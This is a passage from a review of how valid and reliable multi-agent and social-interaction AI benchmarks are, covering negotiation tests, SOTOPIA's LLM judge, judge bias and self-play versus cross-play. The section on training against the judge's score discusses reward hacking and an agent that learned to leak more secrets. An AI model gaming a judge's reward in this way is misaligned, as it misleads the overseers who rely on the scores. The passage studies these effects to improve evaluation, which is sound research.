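# Validity and reliability of benchmarks for multi-agent and social-interaction AI

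## What do these benchmarks test, and what would make a score valid and reliable?

A language agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by sending messages, calling tools or making moves. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to test how these agents deal with other agents and with people. The tasks test whether agents bargain well, keep secrets, divide up work, or help a customer whose request is unclear. Developers then treat the scores as measures of negotiation, coordination or social intelligence. This is justified only if the scores are valid, meaning that they reflect the ability in question, and reliable, meaning that they would be much the same on a second run. Both terms come from psychological testing.

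An episode, meaning one complete run of a scenario from first turn to final score, is hard to score when participants only partly achieve their goals. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a role-play in which one person is selling an antique chair on a patio for $100. The buyer's private goal is to get it for $80, and the seller's is to sell it for $90. The situation is mixed-motive because both want a sale but disagree about the price. They take turns to speak, gesture, act or leave, for at most 20 turns. A human rater or the language model GPT-4 then rates how far each achieved their goal, from 0 to 10. No price satisfies both goals. At $85 each side ends $5 short, and the rater has to decide whether that deserves a 5 or an 8.

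Suppose the buyer gets a 7. Five things produced that number, and the buyer is only one of them.

The buyer is the focal agent, the one whose ability the score is supposed to measure. The evaluator tests the buyer's model together with its harness, the software that supplies the prompts, memory and tools, sets the turn order and decides when to stop.

The seller is the partner, a term that covers opponents as well as allies. As Zhou and colleagues point out, good play depends on how the partner behaves. A seller who hears a high bid should push for more, while one who hears a low bid might defend the price or threaten to walk away. When the partner is also a language model, the result reflects the skill of both models. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier negotiation tests for this and instead uses a simulated partner whose price limit and decision rules the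 evaluator knows.

The scenario also affects scores, sometimes more than expected. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had each model haggle with itself over rice, soap and canned tuna, and varied only who knew the other side's price limit. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the buyer took about 70% of the available gain when only the seller knew both limits, and about 32% when only the buyer did. Game theory predicts the reverse, since information should help the agent that has it. The informed agents made softer opening offers than the uninformed ones and conceded more. All five models in the study showed this reversal, so an evaluator who ran only one of the two conditions could have rated the same model a strong buyer or a weak one, depending on the condition.

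The grader also affects reliability. In the haggling study, code computed the money, and an LLM judge (a language model that reads a transcript and scores it) rated honesty from 0 to 4. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a second model re-judge 11,760 trials, the ordering of their experiments by honesty barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.979, but the absolute scores depended on the judge. Similarly, another rater reading the same transcript could give the chair buyer a 6 instead of a 7.

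The last factor is chance. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and Zhou and colleagues kept that randomness to get varied responses. One different sentence in the third turn can change the rest of the negotiation.

### The main kinds of benchmark

Benchmarks differ in how many of these five ingredients they let vary. *SI-Bench* (2025) sorts tests of social intelligence into question sets on theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want or will do), question sets on social common sense, and interactive role-play. ToMBench is in the first group. Other benchmarks test teams or service work. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes MultiAgentBench, which scores a team by the milestones it reaches. In τ-bench, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined in *Establishing Best Practices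 for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an agent serves a customer played by a language model. In the Concordia Contest, entrants submit agents that must get along with partners they have not met.

| Kind of benchmark | Example | Who or what assigns the score |
|---|---|---|
| Question set on theory of mind | ToMBench | An answer key |
| Role-play with a judge | SOTOPIA | Human raters or an LLM judge |
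| Rule-scored game | TERMS-Bench | Code, from the final price and both price limits |
| Shared team task | MultiAgentBench | A measure of milestones reached |
| Customer service with a simulated user | τ-bench | Code that checks the outcome against the expected one |
| Contest with unfamiliar partners | Concordia Contest | The payoff rules of each scenario |

Scores on a question set are easy to reproduce because there is no live partner and little for a grader to decide, but a question set doesn't test interaction. An agent may know what a seller is thinking and still overpay, and Zhang and colleagues found something close to this. They asked 13 language models to estimate their partner's hidden price limit, urgency and bargaining stance while bargaining. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates but ranked ninth in the gains it extracted. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities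 for the partner's hidden traits closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal reference player. A high theory-of-mind score is therefore weak evidence of bargaining skill, at least in this simulator.

### Validity, applied to the chair

A benchmark's construct is the ability its makers want to measure, and its construct validity is the degree to which the scores reflect that ability and not something else. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators should follow the social sciences in separating debates about what a concept means from debates about whether the tasks and scoring rules capture that meaning.

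For the chair, "good at negotiating" could mean paying little, paying little without damaging relations with the seller, or knowing when to leave. A buyer who gets the chair for $80 by inventing a sick relative does well on one definition and badly on another. Zhou and colleagues score seven dimensions, including goal completion, relationships, secrets, social rules and material benefit. *NICE* (2026), a benchmark built on a review of the psychological literature, divides social intelligence into 4 categories and 11 dimensions. Two tests with the same label can therefore measure different things. Wallach and colleagues add that validity holds for a particular purpose and population, so each new use needs a new check. A chair score might be decent evidence for choosing a model for a second-hand marketplace but poor evidence for choosing one for a labour dispute.

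Zhu and colleagues treat task validity as a separate part of the problem for agent benchmarks. A task is valid if an agent can complete it if and only if it has the target ability. Buying the chair for $80 fails this test if the seller accepts any bid, because a buyer with no skill can succeed, or if the seller never goes below $90, because even a superb negotiator will fail. The choice of scenarios can cause less obvious problems. In the haggling study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so a deal is always worth making and the deal rate cannot identify an agent that never walks away. Zhang and colleagues include episodes in which no acceptable price exists and count agreement there as a failure.

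Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A rule-based grader that searches the seller's last message for "$80" would pass a transcript in which the seller refuses to go as low as $80. Zhu and colleagues warn about such negations in their checklist for benchmark developers.

Comparing tests provides further evidence of validity. Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with tests of other abilities. To gather both in the chair example, an evaluator would rank many models on their performance as buyers, on a different bargaining test, and on a history quiz. The two bargaining rankings should resemble each other more than either resembles the quiz ranking.

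In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on reasoning and knowledge tests often agreed as closely across the two groups as within them, so the two labels did not identify separable abilities. Scores on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than they tracked scores on other bias tests. A typical BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text does not give enough information to tell, and a model may miss this through prejudice or poor reasoning.

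A more troubling finding for social benchmarks, from Desai and colleagues, is that agreement between two benchmarks was more strongly associated with a shared scoring format than with a shared concept. In their regression, a shared format (multiple choice, exact match or LLM judge) had a coefficient of 0.275 and a shared concept 0.138. When they classified format only by whether an LLM judge did the scoring, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the positive effect of shared concept disappeared. All 56 benchmarks were single-turn tests with no partner, and the analysis did not control for general ability, so the figures do not transfer directly to negotiation. But the mechanism could easily transfer, so two role-play tests may agree because the same kind of judge scores both.

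Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with price histories of Amazon products, and the ranking of eleven models stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This is convergent evidence that the ranking does not depend on the invented prices. However, both versions use the same simulated partner and scoring code, so the result provides little evidence about agreement with an independently built test.

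Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts later performance, which for *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) means performance in real deployment. As long as the sellers are simulated, Amazon's price histories cannot show whether the models with the best chair scores would get the lowest prices from human sellers. Evidence from people is scarce more generally. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% covered technical performance and 30% included any human-centred evaluation.

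### How a score can be reliable and invalid

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement. What counts as a repeat depends on which of the five ingredients the evaluator holds fixed. A buyer's average score may be stable over a hundred runs against one seller with one judge, but drop when either changes.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability necessary but insufficient. It is necessary because, if a second run ranks the buyers differently, the first ranking is not evidence of who bargains best. Zhang and colleagues provide a clear example of why it is insufficient. They tested language models alongside a rule that involves no understanding, under which each new offer moves 30% of the remaining distance towards the bargainer's own limit. A buyer with a limit of $100 who opens at $60 would next offer $72, then $80.40, then about $86.30, whatever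 the seller says.

This rule, a single line of arithmetic, closed a deal in 99.9% (± 0.2 points) of the episodes where one was possible. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the language model with the highest deal rate, also closed 99.9%. Deal rate is a very stable measure, but it does not distinguish the best model from the rule.

The same episodes look different when code scores the surplus. For each episode *i*, let Δᵢ be the gap between the buyer's limit and the seller's limit, and let uᵢ be what the focal agent gained, with zero for no deal. The score is the average of uᵢ/Δᵢ over the *N* episodes in which a deal was possible:

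S = (1/N) Σ uᵢ/Δᵢ

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would take $60, the gap is $40, and a buyer who pays $70 keeps $30 of it, for a score of 0.75. On this measure, the 30% rule scores 0.387, Doubao 0.522 and the top model, Claude Opus 4.6, 0.694. The score equals the deal rate multiplied by the average share in the deals that closed, which for Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.993 × 0.699. When nearly every agent closes nearly every deal, the interesting differences are all in the average share, which the deal rate does not measure.

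Deal rate is nearly worthless as evidence of which agent bargains best, but it still shows whether an agent can finish a negotiation at all. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, closed only 52.2% of the feasible deals.

### What the field measures, and how carefully

Multi-agent evaluations test some constructs far more than others. One survey of these evaluations started with 500 Google Scholar results, filtered them with a language model and then by hand, and kept 32 papers, each of which could count in more than one category. Of these, 26 measured failures to coordinate, in which agents with identical goals do not manage to work together. Roughly half covered conflict between agents with differing goals, and only 5 measured collusion, or undesirable cooperation among agents. The counts are approximate because one person did all the sorting and the search was not exhaustive, but the gap between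 26 and 5 is wide enough that the imbalance would remain even with many errors.

All five collusion papers used party games such as Avalon and Werewolf, where players hide their allegiances. This is a problem for construct validity because the rules encourage deception. A high score is much stronger evidence that an agent can conspire than that it would conspire in a job where nobody had asked it to.

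The fullest evidence on how carefully benchmarks are made in general is a systematic review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, screening by GPT-4o mini to 522, and a manual check to 445. Each remaining article introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then coded every article for what it set out to measure, its tasks, its metric, and the support for its claims.

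Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the ability they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about two in five articles gave a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% relied at least partly on constructed ones. The reviewers give the example of a theory-of-mind test in which models read invented conversations and answer questions about what the speakers believe. LLM judges were used in 17.1% of the articles. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the articles a reader cannot tell whether a lead is due to chance.

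In the review, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, though this could be as little as a remark that the tasks resembled real ones. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others aimed at a similar ability, which is the minimum for convergent evidence. These percentages describe language-model benchmarks as a whole, and the review stops in 2024, before most of the negotiation tests above existed. Reviewers also disagreed a fair amount. On 46 articles that two of them coded, average agreement was 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

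## Can a language model grade a social interaction?

SOTOPIA, the source of the chair example, is a good test case because Zhou and colleagues compared its LLM judge with human raters, and later researchers have used its scoring scheme to rank and train agents. The comparison supports the judge's scores much better on some questions, such as whether an agent reached its goal, than on others, such as whether it kept a secret.

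### From a scenario to seven scores

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft 90 scenarios and 40 characters, then corrected them by hand. Each character has a personality, values, a way of making decisions and a secret. What one character can see of the other depends on their relationship. Strangers see nothing, acquaintances see details such as name and occupation, and friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Neither character sees the other's goal. Each scenario had five pairs of characters, which made 450 tasks, and every pairing of four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-70b and MPT-30b) played them.

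After at most 20 turns, GPT-4 reads the transcript and scores each character on seven dimensions, giving a whole number and a written reason for each. Zero is the best possible score for secrets and social rules, because Zhou and colleagues treat discretion and good conduct as the baseline. The last two columns of the table show the correlation between GPT-4's scores and those of human raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

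| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses | Correlation, models playing | Correlation, humans playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Progress towards the private goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | Money, goods or prospects gained or lost | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Change in the relationship and in reputation | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
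| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Leaks of secrets or hidden intentions | 0.22 | not reported |

### How well the judge matched people

The main text of the SOTOPIA paper reports 200 human-rated episodes, but the appendix reports 222, of which 180 had models on both sides and 42 involved at least one person. Two raters from a pool of 43 scored each episode. The researchers chose the pool from 235 candidates, partly by how closely the candidates' ratings matched their own, so the human scores reflect the researchers' reading of the scale to some extent.

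These raters agreed only moderately. Their kappa (agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum) was 0.503 after the researchers merged the 11 points of each scale into five bands. It was 0.382 for goal completion and 0.161 for relationships. No judge can closely match two people who differ this much, so Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the average of the raters' scores.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other explains. This is about 50% for goal completion (0.71²) and about 5% for secrets (0.22²). The figure for secrets is low partly because leaks are rare. Average secret scores are so close to zero that most episodes must contain no leak, so a few unusual episodes determine the correlation. The human raters had a kappa of 0.95 on secrets, the highest of the seven dimensions, probably because they nearly always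 agreed that nothing had leaked.

When people played the characters, the correlation rose slightly for goal completion but fell for financial benefit, believability, knowledge and relationships. Zhou and colleagues write that goal completion was the only dimension on which the correlation did not drop, although their figures also show a rise for social rules. Few episodes involved people, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. Even so, an evaluator who has checked a judge on dialogue between models should check it again before using it to grade people.

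More than 74% of the judge's scores fell within one standard deviation of the human ones, but when it disagreed with people, its scores were more often too high. This was worst for secrets and social rules, where its scores were often well above the whole range of human scores. A privacy or safety check needs the opposite bias, since a lenient judge misses leaks and rule-breaking.

Zhou and colleagues found that describing each band of the scale to GPT-4 did not help. The correlation for goals stayed at 0.71, the one for secrets dropped to 0.03, and the one for social rules turned negative, at −0.59. Llama-2 was a much worse judge than GPT-4, with a correlation of 0.24 even on goals.

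### What moves the overall score

SOTOPIA's overall score is the plain average of the seven dimensions, despite their different ranges. For GPT-4, the published means give

(7.62 + 9.28 + 3.73 + 1.94 + 0.81 − 0.07 − 0.14) / 7 = 3.31

The same sum for MPT-30b, the weakest of the four models, gives 1.87, so GPT-4 leads by 1.44 points.

| Dimension | GPT-4 | MPT-30b | Difference | Share of the lead |
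|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 7.62 | 4.10 | 3.52 | 35% |
| Believability | 9.28 | 6.17 | 3.11 | 31% |
| Knowledge | 3.73 | 2.11 | 1.62 | 16% |
| Relationship | 1.94 | 0.58 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Financial benefit | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 5% |
| Social rules | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Secrets | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −1% |

About two thirds of the lead comes from goal completion and believability. Secrets and social rules contribute almost nothing, and the much weaker model did slightly better on secrets. The seven dimensions have equal weight, but a dimension has little effect on the ranking if all the models score about the same on it. In practice, the overall score mostly measures whether an agent achieves its goal while sounding natural.

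A third of the lead comes from believability, where the judge's scores are weak evidence because their correlation with human ratings was only 0.45. The judge also seems to have overrated weaker models more. Llama-2 averaged 8.10 from the judge and 4.28 from human raters, while GPT-4 averaged 9.28 and 7.63. The comparison is rough because the two sets of averages come from different episodes and the human set leaves out MPT-30b. Taken at face value, though, the judge's scores understate GPT-4's overall lead over Llama-2, which was 0.79 points with the judge and 1.33 with human raters.

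An inconsistency in the financial scale could also distort the average. The original scale runs from −5 to 5, but some later papers list it as 0 to 10, and the reason is unclear. If only the description changed, the scores remain comparable. If judges used a 0-to-10 scale with 5 as neutral, every agent would gain 5 points on that dimension and 5/7, or about 0.71, on the overall score, which is half of GPT-4's lead over MPT-30b. If 0 stayed neutral, judges could not record a loss, so an agent that gave away its savings would score the same as one that broke even.

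The published averages rule out a 5-point shift in at least one case. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports financial averages between 0.31 and 1.16, close to GPT-4's original 0.81. However, the judge could still have used a scale without negative scores. Anyone comparing overall scores across papers should therefore check the judge's prompt first, or compare only the goal scores.

### Did people beat GPT-4?

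Zhou and colleagues also had people play 20 hard tasks. GPT-4 averaged 4.85 on goal completion when its partner was a person. People averaged 5.95 when they played GPT-4 and 6.15 when they played each other. Both human averages were higher than GPT-4's by a statistically significant margin.

This result is good evidence that people did better on tasks where GPT-4 was weak, but it doesn't show who would do better over the whole benchmark. For each task, the researchers estimated the best score that any of the models might reach (its average plus three standard deviations) and the worst that GPT-4 might get (its average minus three). They kept the 20 tasks with the widest gaps between the two, on which GPT-4 was likely to do badly. They didn't select tasks that people find hard. GPT-4 averaged 7.62 across the full set with other models as partners, but there is no human score to compare with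 it, because people didn't play the other 430 tasks.

The sample was also small, with 20 episodes between people and 40 between a person and GPT-4. When human raters replaced the judge, people paired with GPT-4 still scored significantly higher than it did (6.53 to 5.25), but the score for people paired with each other (6.05) was no longer significantly higher than GPT-4's.

The transcripts do suggest a real weakness in GPT-4's bargaining. Given a target price of $454, it sometimes opened with that exact offer, and the haggling then pushed the price above it. People opened at $400 and often finished below $454. GPT-4 also tended to propose compromises, while people held out for what they wanted.

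Later models have far higher scores on the hard tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that averaged 8.06, nearly two points above the human figure (*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*). However, this model played against copies of itself, GPT-4o, a later model, graded it, and the hard set had 70 tasks. Because the partner, judge and tasks all differed from those behind the human figure, the two scores cannot show that the model is better than people.

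### Training on the judge's score

A language model judge is harder to trust when developers train agents to raise its scores, because an agent can learn to exploit any consistent error in the scoring. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Yu and colleagues started from conversations that GPT models had with themselves. A language model read each finished conversation and rated, from 0 to 1, how much each utterance had contributed to the result. The utterance's reward was this rating multiplied by the score for the whole episode. If the buyer of the chair finished with a 9 and one remark had a rating of 0.5, its reward would be 4.5. They calculated these rewards for goals, relationships and knowledge, put them on a common scale and averaged them. They then trained a second model to predict the averaged reward from the conversation so far, and used its predictions to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small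 open model, by reinforcement learning.

Both GPT-4o and people rated the resulting agents on hard tasks. The first row of the table shows an earlier training method for the same benchmark.

| Training | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Rewards for goals, relationships and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

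From the first row to the last, the judge's score rose by 0.97 and the human score by 0.48, about half as much. In the last step, adding the two extra rewards raised the judge's score by 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09.

Yu and colleagues conclude that there was no reward hacking because the gains also appeared with human raters, five different judges and five different partners. This is a good argument against the crudest kind of hacking, in which the score rises but the agent doesn't improve. It is weaker against a milder kind, in which part of the gain comes from habits that language models reward and people do not. A rise of 0.60 next to a rise of 0.09 is what the milder kind would look like. The judge still ranked the final agent's episodes much as people did, with a correlation of 0.866, but scored them nearly two points higher.

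Training with all three rewards also made the agent leak more secrets, which the overall score obscured. On the full set of tasks, an agent that had only learned to imitate GPT-4o averaged −0.09 on secrets, while the agent trained with all three rewards averaged −0.61. The overall score still rose from 3.55 to 3.94, because the extra leaking lowered it by only 0.07 points (0.52 divided by 7). None of the three rewards had this effect alone, so it is hard to say why the combination did. The true decline in keeping secrets may be larger if GPT-4o grades them as leniently as GPT-4 did.

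Wang and colleagues found a different side effect when they trained agents to choose how much to reason before each reply, with a language model rating how far the reply advanced the goal. Early versions wrote longer answers without any better strategy, so the researchers added a penalty for length. Without the penalty, the agent used 1,617 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn instead of 647, and its goal score on hard tasks fell from 7.85 to 7.56. Its overall score was almost unchanged, at 3.56 instead of 3.54, so someone watching only that score would have missed the problem.

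There is also evidence that agents trained on a judge's scores can learn more than how to please the judge. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen agent on SOTOPIA's scores and then tested it, with no further training, in NegotiationArena. This is a set of bargaining games scored by profit, which an agent can't raise by flattering a judge. In a buying-and-selling game against GPT-4o, the agent's average profit was 17.94, compared with 11.90 for the untrained model.

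### Changing the judge

On the hard tasks, Wang and colleagues had three models grade both their Qwen agent and a comparison agent they had trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

| Judge | Wang and colleagues' agent | GRPO agent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.85 | 7.44 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.31 | 7.00 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.58 | 8.44 | 0.14 |

All three judges put the agents in the same order, but the lead with Llama is only a third of the lead with GPT-4o. The choice of judge also affects the scores more than the choice of training method does. A reader who compared the GRPO agent's 8.44 in one paper with the other agent's 7.85 in another would wrongly conclude that the GRPO agent was better. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had checked the two substitute judges against human ratings on this benchmark.

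Yu and colleagues used five judges to score their agents. All five ranked the final agent above the goal-only agent and the imitator, but its goal score ranged from 7.35 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 8.25 with GPT-4. As in the haggling study, the scores depend on the judge, but the ranking seems fairly robust, at least for a few clearly different agents.

### Checking judges against known results

Human raters are an imperfect standard, so some researchers compare judges' scores with results that do not depend on opinion. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play a tournament of 22 social games whose rules decide the outcome. Qwen3.8-27B then scored every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. From the 18 competitive games, they took 15,501 pairs of players from the same episode who finished with different results. The judge gave the more successful player the higher overall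 score in 92.5% of the pairs, counting ties as half.

The transcripts included the results, which makes this agreement less impressive. A judge that has read that the werewolves won can give a werewolf a high score for goal completion without understanding the play. When He and colleagues left out goal completion, agreement fell to 81.0%. Hindsight may have raised even this figure, since a judge that knows who won may also rate the winner as more believable or better informed. To test this, an evaluator would have to remove the results from the transcripts and run the judge again.

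In the same study's six games with hidden roles, the judge's scores for secret keeping correlated at 0.67 with an outside test of theory of mind and at 0.77 with an outside test of privacy, but at only 0.10 and 0.09 with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. One would expect this pattern if the judge were picking up discretion rather than general ability. The evidence comes from ten models, but it suggests that a newer judge may do better on the dimension where GPT-4 did worst.

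He and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the models' average judge scores and their tournament ratings. However, the models ranged from GPT-5-mini to one with 1.7 billion parameters, and models this different are not hard to rank.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compares how language-model judges rank customer-service agents with how the agents rank by task success. The study tested 25 agents, built from 14 models by six companies, in about 3,700 conversations. It used airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Mostly deterministic checks established whether the agent did what the customer needed. The judge read the whole transcript, including the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls. With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, the two rankings correlated at 0.94 across all 25 agents. Among the 11 most successful agents, the correlations for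 four judges were between 0.25 and 0.51, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Why a wide field flatters a judge

Much of this drop is arithmetic. Suppose that a judge's score is the agent's true ability plus an unrelated error. Let σ_T be the standard deviation of ability across the agents and σ_E the standard deviation of the errors. The correlation between score and ability is then

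r = σ_T / √(σ_T² + σ_E²)

The success rates of the 25 agents have a standard deviation of about 0.20. For the correlation to be 0.94, the judge's errors must have a standard deviation of about 0.073 on the same scale:

0.20 / √(0.20² + 0.073²) = 0.94

The top 11 agents are much closer together, with a standard deviation of about 0.063. If the judge makes errors of the same size, its correlation becomes

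0.063 / √(0.063² + 0.073²) = 0.65

The judge is no worse than before, but the differences it has to detect are a third of the size, which statisticians call range restriction. The calculation is approximate because the formula is for Pearson correlations and Bodhwani and colleagues report rank correlations. It also gives a somewhat higher figure than the 0.25 to 0.51 they found, although with only 11 agents the gap could easily be chance.

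The range of scores affects the SOTOPIA correlations as well. A test that includes both GPT-4 and MPT-30b gives a judge many easy contrasts, so a correlation of 0.71 on goal completion is weak evidence of how well the judge would separate two good negotiators. Agents rarely leaked secrets, so range restriction lowers the correlation for that dimension.

Developers usually have to choose between similar candidates, so Bodhwani and colleagues also counted how often the judge preferred the less successful agent of a pair. When success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, this happened in 0.9% of pairs. When they differed by less, it happened in 31% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 50.0%), compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The judge may not be wrong in all of these cases, because the best agents' success rates have standard errors of about 3 points each, and a difference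 of less than about 8 points between two of them could be due to chance.

Adding more judges did not reduce errors. The average of all four judges got 27 of the 87 close pairs wrong, the same number as the best single judge. Their scores were highly correlated, so each extra judge added little independent evidence. The five judges that Yu and colleagues used to rule out reward hacking may have the same problem. Declining to rank a pair when the gap between the judge's scores was within its sampling noise did help. It cut the error rate to 14.8% on the remaining pairs, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

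Some errors near the top of the ranking may also be systematic. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as judges, both ranked the three GPT agents in the top three. One of these agents, a version of GPT-5.4, completed 74% of its tasks, while a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that completed 87% came fourth with one judge and ninth with the other.

Compared with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 was also more generous to Claude agents than to other agents, by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Bodhwani and colleagues describe this as Claude favouring its own family, but the comparison would look the same if GPT-5.5 were favouring GPT agents. Self-preference may also have affected SOTOPIA's results, because GPT-4 wrote the tasks, played in them and graded the results. But human raters also ranked GPT-4 first, so self-preference cannot explain all of its lead.

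### When people are the wrong standard

Most checks of LLM judges, including SOTOPIA's, test whether the judge agrees with people. Bodhwani and colleagues show that a judge can pass such a check and still be useless for telling whether an agent succeeded. Three people rated satisfaction in 150 of the customer-service conversations without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. Two language models rated the same conversations, and their scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85 and 0.83, about as high as the people's agreement with each other. But satisfaction was almost unrelated to success. Of the 40 conversations that people rated at least 5 out of 7, 23 (57.5%) had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample.

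The judge's information and instructions made a large difference. In the larger set of conversations, 40.2% failed. Of those the fully informed judge rated highly, 20.0% failed, compared with 32.7% of those rated highly by a model that saw no tool calls and judged only how the conversation felt. SOTOPIA's judge is closer to the informed one, since it reads the private goals and the whole conversation.

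Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately impaired some agents to see how much satisfaction could differ from success. One agent was limited to six steps, too few to complete any of its tasks. People still gave it an average of 4.64 out of 7, higher than they gave seven of the eight working versions.

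## How much does a score depend on the partners?

In the party game Werewolves, a few players are secretly werewolves and the villagers try to vote them out. When He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play the werewolves, it won 89% of its games against other models but only 37% when it also played the villagers. The rules and the grader were the same, so the opponents must explain most of the difference. GPT-5-mini is a good villager. In the tournament, 77% of its daytime votes were for a werewolf, while the four smallest models voted no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues also found in SOTOPIA that a weak partner lowers a model's score.

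The 89% and 37% figures both depend on the other players as well as on GPT-5-mini's ability as a werewolf. The full results for several models in a two-player game would form a grid, with a row for each focal agent and a column for each partner. The diagonal holds the self-play results, in which a model plays with a copy of itself, and the other cells hold the cross-play results. A single score is an average over some of these cells, chosen by the evaluator.

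### Self-play and cross-play

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define the cross-play score of agents *i* and *j* as

J(i, j) = ½ [J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)]

where πᵢ¹ is the way agent *i* plays role 1, πⱼ² is the way agent *j* plays role 2, and J is the average score that the two earn together. The formula averages over both ways of assigning the roles because an agent may be better at one role than at the other.

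Their simplest game shows how self-play can mislead. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall that blocks Bob's view. She can end the game for 1 point, remove the wall at a loss of 5 points, or signal to Bob at no loss by leaving a light on or off. Bob then guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or gives up for 0.5. If they had agreed beforehand what the light means, they would earn 10 every time. Without an agreement, two agents that each pick a meaning at random earn 10 half the time and −10 half the time, for an average of 0. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 every time, so Alice should do that with a stranger.

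Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on to signal a cat, so it did well when paired with itself. In one recorded game, its partner GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean a dog, and the pair failed. An evaluator who looked only at self-play would conclude that Gemini had solved the game. Other models could not rely on a convention even when paired with themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so in only about 5% and otherwise turned the light on, whatever the animal.

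Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, had run into this problem years earlier. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports results for twelve agents trained with the same method, differing only in network design and random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 out of a possible 25 with the partners they had trained with, and 2.52 with each other. For example, one agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner it had not trained with took this as "play your second card".

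The proposed remedy, other-play, shuffles the colours separately for each player during training so that a pair can't settle on a private code for one colour. Combined with an extra training task, it raised the cross-play score to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a standard self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so cross-play between such similar agents poorly predicted how well it would play with people.

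Results were similar in Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) reports that agents trained in self-play did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed for that partner. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, but less strongly. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that even in the simplest kitchen, when a person left plates on several counters, some agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down an onion, although they could carry out every step needed to make the soup.

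The newest language models have narrowed the gap considerably. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write a program to play each game, test it in self-play and revise it. They told the models that the program would have to work with independently written partners. The table compares some of the results with those of older methods. Each cross-play figure comes from separate runs of the same method or model.

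| Game | Agent | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, one layout | Reinforcement learning in self-play | 154 | −55 |
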